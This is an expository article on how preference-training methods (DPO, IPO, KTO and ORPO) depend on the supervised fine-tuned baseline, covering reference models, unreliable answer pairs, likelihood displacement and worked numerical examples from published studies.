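# How preference training depends on the supervised fine-tuned model it starts from

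## The fine-tuned baseline and the answer pairs built from it

Preference training adjusts a language model that can already write fluent text. Each training example is a prompt with two answers and a label recording which is better, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer labelled better. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from example answers, called the supervised fine-tuned model or *baseline*, and they often use it to write the answers in the pairs. Practitioners often say that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) need a strong baseline that produces reliable preferred answers, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) depend less on one.

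### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every possible first token of the answer, then to every possible second token given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

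where π stands for the model. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so any particular one is extremely improbable, and researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. To *sample* an answer is to draw each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can give a different answer every time.

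Training changes the numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that some texts become more probable and others less. Because every answer to every prompt depends on the same parameters, making one answer more probable also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to prompts that never appeared in training.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to continue text taken mostly from the web, but not yet to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may well continue with more questions about capitals. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers by minimizing −log π(y | x) for each prompt x and answer y. After SFT, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

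SFT only raises the probability of the examples it has, and it cannot mark an answer as bad. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to follow it with preference training. Each item in preference training is a prompt with a *chosen* answer, the one marked better, and a *rejected* answer, the one marked worse. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to score answers as the labels would, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO and IPO train the language model directly on the pairs. KTO uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, which developers can get by splitting pairs.

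DPO, IPO and KTO also need a *reference model*, a frozen copy of some earlier model, usually the baseline. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the usual DPO set-up, in which the trained model and the reference start from the same saved SFT model and only the trained one changes. DPO measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. If the trained model has doubled the probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference and halved that of the rejected one, the *margin* between the two answers is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. When the two models start out identical, the margin of every pair starts at zero, however good or bad the baseline is. ORPO uses no reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which combines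 fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage.

### The baseline's two roles

Preference training starts from the baseline, which is usually the reference model as well. The baseline may also generate the *candidates*, the answers used to build the pairs. In the standard procedure, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the SFT model is the baseline for everything that follows and also generates the pairs of answers that human evaluators compare.

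A weak fine-tuned model causes different problems as a starting point, as a reference and as a source of answers. As a starting point, it gives good answers little probability, so training has to raise that probability further. It also makes a poor reference. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference, is badly calibrated for answers to which the reference gives very low probability. When the weak model supplies the candidate answers, there may be no good ones to choose, and a method that trains on a fixed dataset gets no direct signal about answers the dataset lacks. Raheja and Pochhi make that last point about DPO and IPO, but it also holds for KTO and ORPO whenever they train on a fixed set of answers.

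The model that preference training starts from does not have to generate the answer pairs. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen answers from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and their rejected answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The baseline supplied neither, so any weakness it had could only matter as a starting point. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, a machine translation paper, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) define the reference in DPO as the model that generated the answers, but they train TowerInstruct-7B on translations from itself and five other systems.

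Researchers call a pair *on-policy* when its answers were sampled from the model being trained, and *off-policy* when they came from people or other models. Pairs sampled from the baseline are strictly on-policy only at the first step, because training then moves the model away from the baseline while the pairs stay fixed.

The claim about the four methods can refer to either role, and its supporters have meant both. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024), which introduced the method, discusses the starting point: without SFT first, its DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while its KTO models did not. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi et al., 2024) also varies the starting point, comparing methods from fine-tuned and merely pretrained versions of the same model. *SeaPO* (2025) is concerned with the quality of the answers, and calls DPO more susceptible to noisy data and KTO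 less sensitive to sample quality. The advice on IPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, does not fit the claim. It recommends IPO over DPO when the preference data are noisy, which would make IPO one of the robust methods, at least where labels are the problem.

The two senses are easy to confuse. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a small study of a 350-million-parameter model, found that DPO alone did worse than SFT. The researchers suspected both noisy labels and a base model that often gave poor or empty responses. The base model could have been a poor starting point or a poor source of training data, and these problems need different fixes. The two roles may also interact. According to *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO's training signal when the reference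 model is poorly aligned with human preferences, so the same ambiguous pair might harm one model more than another.

### Where the pairs come from

In the oldest method, a human labeller reads two answers, often both from the baseline, and marks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noted that two samples from a single model are often so similar that no label is clearly right, and that labellers often disagreed even when they understood the task in similar ways.

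A stronger model can write the answers, as in the Qwen pairs, or act as the *judge*, meaning whatever decides which candidate is better (a person, a model, a metric or an automatic checker). Developers disagree about how much the source of the answers matters. According to Lambert, work around Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, suggested that at least some answers should come from the model being trained, so that the loss acts on text the model would actually write. According to the later "Delta Learning" view, which is behind the Qwen pairs, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than who wrote them.

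The third arrangement depends most on the baseline. Developers sample several candidates per prompt from it, a judge ranks them, and the top and bottom candidates become the pair. Agrawal and colleagues applied this rule to their six translation systems, using an automatic metric as the judge after checking it against professional linguists. The linguist had also ranked the metric's top choice among five translations best 47% of the time for English to German and 49% for Chinese to English. A random pick would have matched roughly 26% and 39% of the time, based on how often each system ranked first, including ties. So the metric provided some information about which translation was best, but not much for Chinese. The systems were all strong and their translations were close in quality, which is the hardest case for a judge. Picking the best and worst of six should widen the gap.

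The two answers in a pair can also come from different sources. For a number puzzle with checkable solutions, *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) took the chosen answers from the SFT data and used the model's own failed attempts as the rejected ones. A weak baseline cannot make the chosen answers in such pairs worse, and it produces many failed attempts.

### Three kinds of unreliable pair

A pair is *reversed* when the judge chooses the worse answer. For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the judge might choose "Sydney" and reject the correct answer, "Canberra". Training on a reversed pair makes the worse answer more probable relative to the better one.

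Both answers in a pair can be bad. If the judge chooses "Sydney" over "Melbourne" as the capital of Australia, neither label would be correct, and the pair doesn't mention Canberra. When a question has a single right answer, a model learns nothing useful from such a pair. For tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summaries or essays, it can still learn from two poor answers if one is clearly better.

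The two answers can also be too close to rank, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Both are right, so the judge's choice reflects chance or a preference for one phrasing.

It is easy to underestimate how common the last two are, because a labelling form with only two buttons forces a winner every time. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), evaluators comparing models trained by several teams could also choose "tie" or "both fail". They compared one team's SFT model with its version after DPO on 100 prompts from outside that team's own set, and recorded 45 ties, 35 double failures and only 20 winners. The same comparison for a second team gave 38 ties and no double failures, so the rates vary a lot with the model and the prompts. These comparisons were used to evaluate finished models, but if someone had turned the first team's answers into training pairs with a forced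 choice, four in five labels would have meant very little.

### Four candidates per prompt

When the baseline is weak, few prompts yield both a correct and an incorrect answer to pair. Suppose every prompt has one correct answer, and the baseline gives it with probability *p*. If four candidates are drawn independently for each prompt, all four are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁴ and all four are right with probability p⁴. Otherwise the prompt has at least one of each. At p = 0.05, 81% of prompts have no correct candidate and 19% have both kinds, compared with 13% and 84% respectively at p = 0.40.

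Each prompt now gives one pair, with one correct and one incorrect answer where its candidates include both. We assume the judge picks the correct answer in 80% of these mixed pairs, which is plausible for a hard task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. If each comparison had a right label and the experts erred independently, that rate would fit experts who are right about 83% of the time.

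| Share of all pairs | Weak baseline (p = 0.05) | Strong baseline (p = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer chosen over incorrect | 15% | 68% |
| Incorrect answer chosen over correct | 4% | 17% |
| Two incorrect answers | 81% | 13% |
| Two correct answers | under 0.1% | 3% |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The strong baseline yields more reversed pairs than the weak one, 17 in a hundred compared with 4. But correct labels outnumber reversed ones by four to one for both baselines, because that ratio depends only on the judge. The *alignment direction* is whether training raises or lowers the probability of answers that are in fact better. Among the mixed pairs, random errors reverse this direction only when the judge is right less than half the time, whatever *p* is. The weak baseline instead dilutes the signal, since correct labels exceed reversed ones by only 11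 pairs per hundred prompts, compared with 51 for the strong baseline, and another 81 pairs contain no right answer.

Sampling more candidates would help, but the weak baseline needs about 36 per prompt to reach the share of mixed prompts that the strong baseline gets from four.

The example may overstate the number of mixed pairs because it assumes the developer knows enough about the right answers to pair a correct candidate with an incorrect one. If the developer paired two of the four candidates at random, only 9.5% of the weak baseline's pairs and 48% of the strong one's would be mixed. The example also treats all prompts as equally hard. A baseline with an average of 0.05 would produce no mixed pairs if it always solved one prompt in twenty and never solved the rest. A better baseline doesn't always produce more mixed pairs either. At p = 0.95, the share of prompts with a mixed pair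 among their four candidates falls back to 19%, but nearly all the remaining pairs hold two correct answers, so a careless judge can do less harm.

Real baselines can be this uneven. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a Cantonese reasoning model, two SFT models each answered 60,850 questions four times before any pairs were built. The smaller model left out its reasoning in 64.5% of answers and the larger in 13.2%. If the samples were independent, all four of the smaller model's answers would lack reasoning on about 17% of the questions, and all four of the larger model's on almost none. SFT does not guarantee a strong baseline, and here it caused part of the problem, because the smaller model lost the reasoning format during that stage.

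So far the judge's errors have been random, so its choices between two wrong answers roughly cancel out over many prompts. A consistent preference does not cancel out, and Lambert notes that judges such as GPT-4 favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. Suppose the judge always picks the longer of two wrong answers but keeps its 80% accuracy on the mixed pairs. For the weak baseline, 81 pairs in a hundred then reward length and only 15 reward correctness. The preference for length is also easier to learn, because it is the same in every pair, while the correct answer changes with each prompt. If correct answers tend to be short, training towards length lowers their probability, and the alignment direction can turn negative even though the judge is right on four mixed pairs in five. For the strong baseline, the same preference decides about 16 pairs in a hundred, while the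 judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one in 68.

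## How DPO and IPO respond to unreliable pairs

A judge's mistakes affect the model only through the loss, the number that training reduces. DPO and IPO both compute their losses from the margin, so a bad pair has a similar effect under both at first. The methods differ mainly in how much that pair can eventually change the model.

### Two losses and one margin

For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the margin is

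u = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* with the loss

DPO loss = −log σ(βu), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

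IPO loss = (u − 1/(2τ))²

The developer sets β and τ, and larger values are meant to keep the model closer to the reference. The DPO loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows and never reaches zero. The IPO loss reaches zero when the margin equals 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1, and rises if the margin grows further.

The slope of each loss gives the strength with which a pair pushes its own margin upwards:

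DPO push = βσ(−βu)

IPO push = 1/τ − 2u

At the start, u = 0 for every pair, so the push is β/2 under DPO and 1/τ under IPO. Neither formula has a term for the quality of an answer, so a correct pair, a reversed pair and a pair of two wrong answers all get the same weight, and the first step follows the labels. Pairs can still affect the parameters by different amounts, because the push acts on the difference between the changes that would raise each answer's log-probability. For two similar answers, those changes mostly cancel.

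DPO and IPO weight reversed pairs more differently as training goes on. Suppose most pairs on some topic have correct labels, and the model learns enough from them that the margin of one reversed pair falls to −5. With β = τ = 0.1, DPO's weight on that pair rises by about a quarter, from 0.050 to 0.062, while IPO's doubles, from 10 to 20. Only the proportions matter, because the learning rate rescales both. DPO's weight can never exceed twice its starting value, but IPO's has no upper limit. Rafailov and colleagues consider DPO's weighting important because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and a version without it could make the model degenerate. On a reversed pair, though, the weighting trains the model harder toward the wrong order when the model has the order right.

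### How far a reversed label carries the model

Suppose several people label the same pair and a share *e* of them get it the wrong way round. Taking u as the margin of the better answer over the worse one, the average DPO loss is

−(1 − e) log σ(βu) − e log σ(−βu)

Its slope is zero when σ(βu) = 1 − e, which gives the best margin:

u = log((1 − e)/e) / β

For IPO, the average loss is (1 − e)(u − 1/(2τ))² + e(u + 1/(2τ))², and the best margin is

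u = (1 − 2e) / (2τ)

| Labels on the pair | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% reversed | 13.9 | 3 | 12 |
| 40% reversed | 4.1 | 1 | 4 |
| 60% reversed | −4.1 | −1 | −4 |
| One label, correct | no finite optimum | 5 | 20 |
| One label, reversed | no finite optimum | −5 | −20 |

DPO's margin of 13.9 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about a million, while IPO's margin of 3 multiplies them by 20. Much of IPO's apparent caution comes from setting β and τ to the same number. With τ = 0.025, its margins for repeated labels are close to DPO's (last column). For both losses, the sign of the margin depends only on whether most labels are right, so at e = 0.6 both train the model towards the worse answer.

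The methods really differ when all the labels on a pair agree, and in most preference datasets they agree trivially, because each pair has only one. DPO then has no finite optimum. A larger margin always lowers the loss, so in theory the rejected answer's probability goes to zero whatever the value of β. IPO stops at 1/(2τ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this matters even when the judge is fairly good. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, a small sample of labels can easily be unanimous, and DPO would then treat the preference as certain. (Five independent labels would all favour the better answer 33% of the time.)

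They tested this on a toy problem with three possible answers and no language model. The data held one comparison for each pair of answers: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A for every value they tried of τ, which they also use for DPO's β. IPO stayed near the uniform reference when τ was large. Developers rarely train a language model long enough to reach such an extreme. Stopping early limits DPO's margin, but the limit then depends on the length of training and less on β.

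IPO therefore limits how far a wrong label moves the model. The label still moves the model in the wrong direction, and IPO limits the effect of correct labels just as much. The practitioners' advice to prefer IPO for noisy data is sound if the danger is that a few wrong labels will move the model too far. IPO does not protect against a judge who is wrong more often than right, or who consistently prefers longer answers.

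These calculations assume that each pair's margin can change independently, but in a language model all the margins depend on the same parameters. If a hundred similar prompts each have one label and 20 of those labels are wrong, what the model learns from the prompts' shared features may be close to the 20% row of the table. With enough capacity and passes through the data, the model can also memorise the 20 wrong labels, in which case the single-label rows describe it better.

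### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Both losses depend only on the difference between two log-ratios, so neither requires the chosen answer to become more probable. If the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to an eighth, the margin is 1.39, the same as in the earlier example where the chosen answer's probability doubled. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both methods keep the ratio between the two answers' probabilities near the reference's ratio, without keeping each answer's probability near its reference value.

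Suppose the baseline answers "Sydney" 30% of the time and "Melbourne" 20% of the time when asked for Australia's capital, and the judge chooses "Sydney". If training lowers these to 15% and 2.5%, it frees 32.5 percentage points for other answers. Training on two wrong answers has helped if "Canberra" receives those points, but the loss is the same whichever answers receive them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this for IPO in a small case with three possible answers, only two of which are compared. Every solution with the right ratio between the compared answers' probabilities minimizes the loss, so the third answer can have almost any probability.

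In practice, the freed probability can shift to harmful answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen answers' probability during successful training. To isolate it, they used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers such as "Yes", "No" and "Never". They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated the test with ten different prompts.

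The chosen token's probability dropped in every reported setting, and the largest drop in each ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gain went to variants such as lower-case "yes", which is harmless. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" gained instead. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had skipped SFT, so SFT is not the cause.

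Razin and colleagues trace this effect to how a model represents tokens. The model has a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector lines up with an internal vector computed from the prompt. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the subtraction removes the large part that their vectors have in common. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may line up with "Yes".

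For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺, and it is higher for pairs that the model represents as more alike. They sorted a public preference dataset by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters that differ between the two answers did not predict the effect.

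Their largest experiment used pairs built in the usual way for a baseline. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers per unsafe prompt, and had a judge mark refusals as better than compliance. A separate reward model broke ties. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but on the training prompts Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts.

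Labelling errors cannot explain much of this, because breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers. The second test more closely resembles training from a weak baseline, which produced two wrong answers for 81% of prompts in the earlier four-candidate example. But a fairly good baseline can have the same problem, as these two models did, because it produces many pairs of two good answers.

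Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. DPO also worked as intended on a set of human-labeled answers from many other models. The experiment concerns refusals, where one answer is clearly the opposite of the other. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may be harmless there.

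### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain part of the same decline differently in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, by studying how one training step on one answer changes the probabilities of all the others. A model computes token probabilities by exponentiating each token's score and dividing by the sum of the results. When a step pushes one token's probability down, the score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these tokens gains the most, and unlikely ones can become even less likely although the step doesn't push them down directly.

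The effect appears in a small calculation where four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and a single large step (step size 1) pushes one of them down.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 6% |

(The last column adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

Pushing down the rare token D frees less than four percentage points of probability, but A gains eleven. The rest comes from B and C, so if C is the correct answer, rejecting D makes C less likely. Pushing down A raises all the others. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the *squeezing effect* and prove it for a simple classifier. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is less likely and when the model already concentrates its probability on few tokens.

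DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, which complicates the calculation. At the first token where the two answers differ, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token except the two that the answers use there. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so no upward push directly offsets the downward push on the rejected one. Experiments are needed to determine whether the squeezing effect persists in a real model.

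Ren and Sutherland trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. At regular intervals they measured the log-probability of the chosen answer, the rejected answer, rephrasings of both and unrelated text. Almost all of these fell during DPO. To find where the probability went, they also tracked the most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen during SFT (−130 to −90). DPO had reinforced the output the model was already most likely to produce. That output may be a good answer if the baseline is strong, but it is often wrong if the baseline is weak.

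The margin doesn't prevent this, because u starts at 0 for every pair. Even if the reference gives the rejected answer a millionth of the chosen answer's probability, DPO pushes it down as hard as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a follow-up on models that take images as well as text, attributes the squeezing effect to these "easy negatives" and finds that DPO's weighting is often too weak to suppress the push on them.

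Ren and Sutherland's account supports using on-policy pairs, because a model rarely samples answers to which it assigns very low probability. The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs and still went badly. The two results are compatible because sampling from the model avoids very unlikely rejected answers but also tends to produce two answers of the same kind. A developer who samples from the baseline still has to check that the chosen and rejected answers differ enough.

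More SFT does not solve the problem either. Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of the chosen answers falls further during DPO after longer SFT. To counter this, they run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable. They compared this method with ordinary SFT followed by the same DPO training, using ChatGPT and Claude 3 as judges.

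| Passes of DPO | Wins for the remedy, ChatGPT | Wins for the remedy, Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model that had learned from rejected answers was slightly worse before DPO but better afterwards. The judges disagree considerably about the size of the gain, and the largest model in the study was small. As Ren and Sutherland say, the remedy also assumes that the rejected answers are often reasonable. A weak baseline's rejected answers may not be, and SFT on them would then teach errors that DPO has to remove.

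### What a weak reference leaves in place

The reference also affects where training ends. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the goal of earning high reward while staying close to the reference, and the model that best meets this goal is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution reweights the reference. An answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability however good it is, and a very rare one needs a large advantage in reward to become common. The same holds for any pair under either loss, because the definition of the margin implies

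π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × e^u

Suppose a weak reference model gives "Sydney" a probability of 50% and "Canberra" 0.1%, making the wrong answer 500 times as likely. A correctly labelled pair must reach a margin of 6.2 before the two answers are equally likely, but IPO with τ = 0.1 stops at 5. At that margin, the loss is zero and the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" have risen by a factor of 148, but "Sydney" is still more than three times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, in general, IPO ranks every pair correctly only if 1/(2τ) is large enough to outweigh the reference model's preference for the wrong answer.

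DPO has no such stopping point. Even when 20% of repeated labels are reversed, its best margin of 13.9 would make "Canberra" about 2,000 times as likely as "Sydney". A developer using IPO can lower τ to get a larger margin, but wrong labels then move the model further too. IPO's limit is therefore most useful when the reference is good and some labels are wrong, but it preserves a poor reference's mistakes when the labels are right.

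The baseline also both generates the answers and serves as the reference, and the two effects compound here. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1%, four sampled answers will include "Canberra" for only about one prompt in 250, so a pair that could correct the mistake seldom exists. Answers from another source would supply the pair, but training would still have to move the model away from the reference's low probability for "Canberra".

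Rafailov and colleagues wanted the reference model to match the source of the answers, so they used the SFT model that had generated the pairs if it was available. Otherwise, they trained a reference model on the dataset's chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. This training makes the chosen answers more likely before DPO begins, which helps only if those answers are good.

### How the pool of answers changes the solution

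Even with perfect labels, the answers that a developer samples can change what IPO learns. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work out how in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers and assume that the probability of a judge preferring any answer to any other is known exactly, as if every pair had unlimited labels. Both answers in a pair come independently from the same pool, every answer on the list has some chance of appearing, and training reaches the exact optimum. IPO's solution is then

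π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/τ)

where w(y) is the answer's average win rate against the pool, and an answer meeting itself counts as half a win. (Their paper writes β for 1/τ.) An answer's score therefore depends on which opponents it meets.

Suppose a good answer A beats a slightly worse answer B 73% of the time and a bad answer C 99.3% of the time, while B beats C 98.2% of the time. If a weak baseline produces C in 90% of samples and A and B in 5% each, A's average win rate is only 0.03 higher than B's. With τ = 0.1, the margin between them is 0.33, which favours A by a factor of 1.4. If a stronger baseline produces A and B in 40% of samples each, the margin is 1.87 and the factor is 6.5. With the weak baseline, most comparisons are against C, which A and B both beat almost every time, so they provide little information about which of the two is better.

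DPO, by contrast, has the same ideal solution for both pools in this example, provided it has unlimited labels. The win rates fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a single score and the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. DPO can therefore match every win rate at once. With a finite number of labels, the weak pool would contain few comparisons between A and B, and DPO would estimate the difference between their scores poorly.

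For some preferences, the pool can even change how IPO ranks the answers. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. In a pool with equal shares of each, B's average win rate is 63% and A's is 55%, so IPO ranks B first even though A beats both other answers. If A and B each make up 45% of the pool, A comes out narrowly ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed pool avoids such failures for every possible set of preferences. They also prove that when one answer beats all the others, it ranks first under some pool, and the pools in their proof consist mostly of good answers. This supports the claim that IPO needs a strong baseline, at least as a source of answers.

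The order of the answers cannot change if preferences grow stronger with distance in the ranking, so that the best answer beats the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. If the win rates also meet a further condition, a pool with a larger share of good answers only widens the gaps between them. The resulting model writes the top answers more often, and its output varies less.

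These results assume that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently from one pool. This does not hold if a developer pairs the best and worst of several candidates, or takes chosen answers from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. The theory also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted independently, so it leaves out the displacement that Razin and colleagues traced to shared representations.

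Developers sometimes repeat the procedure, sampling new pairs from the latest model and updating the reference. Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds with four answers per prompt, using preferences they built from human quality ratings. For 4,924 prompts with a consistent ranking, the probabilities concentrated on the top answer. This effect was stronger when the sampling was more on-policy, the updates were larger or the reference followed the model more closely. For 118 prompts whose preferences were circular, with each answer beating the next and the last beating the first, the same settings could make the model keep oscillating. Their analysis of DPO predicts both behaviours.

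When rankings are consistent, the theory also implies that the first reference and the first pool lose most of their influence over many rounds, so a weak baseline would matter less. This depends on every good answer having a real chance of being sampled, and a weak baseline may never sample some of them. Repeated training also follows the judge's own ranking, so if the judge prefers longer answers, the model would concentrate on the longest ones.

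## How KTO and ORPO respond to the same pairs

DPO and IPO learn only from the margin between two answers. KTO scores each answer separately, so it can give some wrong labels less weight and can work without pairs. ORPO adds supervised training on the chosen answer, which helps a weak starting model but also teaches it that answer's flaws.

### KTO's loss for single answers

For a prompt x and an answer y, KTO uses the log-ratio that makes up half of the margin:

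r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the trained model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss then depends on the label:

Desirable answer: loss = λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

Undesirable answer: loss = λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

KTO training therefore moves desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. The developer sets the class weights λ_D and λ_U, which both default to 1. The shape of the loss comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and react less to each further gain or loss.

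The reference point z₀ is defined as the average of r over answers sampled from the trained model. Sampling is slow, so the *KTO* paper estimates z₀ by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. Each update treats z₀ as a constant. If training raises r for a desirable answer only by moving the whole model away from the reference model, z₀ rises too and the loss barely falls, which discourages such changes.

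How much z₀ matters in KTO depends on the starting model. If that model has already been fine-tuned on the same desirable answers, the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero, so developers can set it to zero. Otherwise, they need to estimate it.

### Examples that the model contradicts

The slope of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Writing s = σ(β(r − z₀)), the strength with which an example pushes its own answer's log-probability is

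KTO push = λβs(1 − s)

KTO's push is upwards for a desirable answer and downwards for an undesirable one. DPO's push on a pair is βσ(−βu). The table compares the two pushes without the constants β and λ. A scaled value is positive if the model has moved towards the label since training began and negative if it has moved away.

| Scaled value | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
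| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO and KTO both give less weight to examples the model has already learned, but they differ on examples it strongly contradicts. When the input to the sigmoid in each loss is −4, DPO's weight is nearly twice its starting value, while KTO's has fallen to 7% of its starting value.

The *KTO* paper argues that this protects the model from mislabelled data. Real feedback is noisy, so an answer labelled desirable may be mislabelled if the model has moved far away from it. The paper also acknowledges that KTO can underfit by ignoring examples that are correct but hard to learn, and suggests countering this with a lower β and more passes through the data. It expects DPO to do better when preference data contain little noise and few contradictions.

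One of the paper's experiments tests the shape of the loss directly. The researchers trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B for one pass on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then repeated the run with −log σ in place of 1 − σ. This change gives contradicted examples a large weight, as in DPO.

| Training after SFT | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 |
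| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

With the changed shape, KTO did about as well as DPO, so the fading weight seems to account for most of KTO's lead on these two benchmarks. Nobody checked which examples were down-weighted, so the result does not show that the gain came from ignoring wrong labels. Training also started from a fine-tuned model, so the gain is not evidence that KTO copes better with a weak starting model.

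A scaled value of −4 is also far from where training starts. With β = 0.1, the answer's log-probability must fall 40 below the reference point. That is possible for a 200-token answer, where each token's probability would drop by 18% on average, but a one-word answer such as "Canberra" would have to become about 10¹⁷ times less likely. In the earlier example of a reversed pair whose margin had dropped to −5, DPO's weight rose by a quarter. KTO's weight would fall only from 0.250 to 0.235, even if the whole drop came from the chosen answer.

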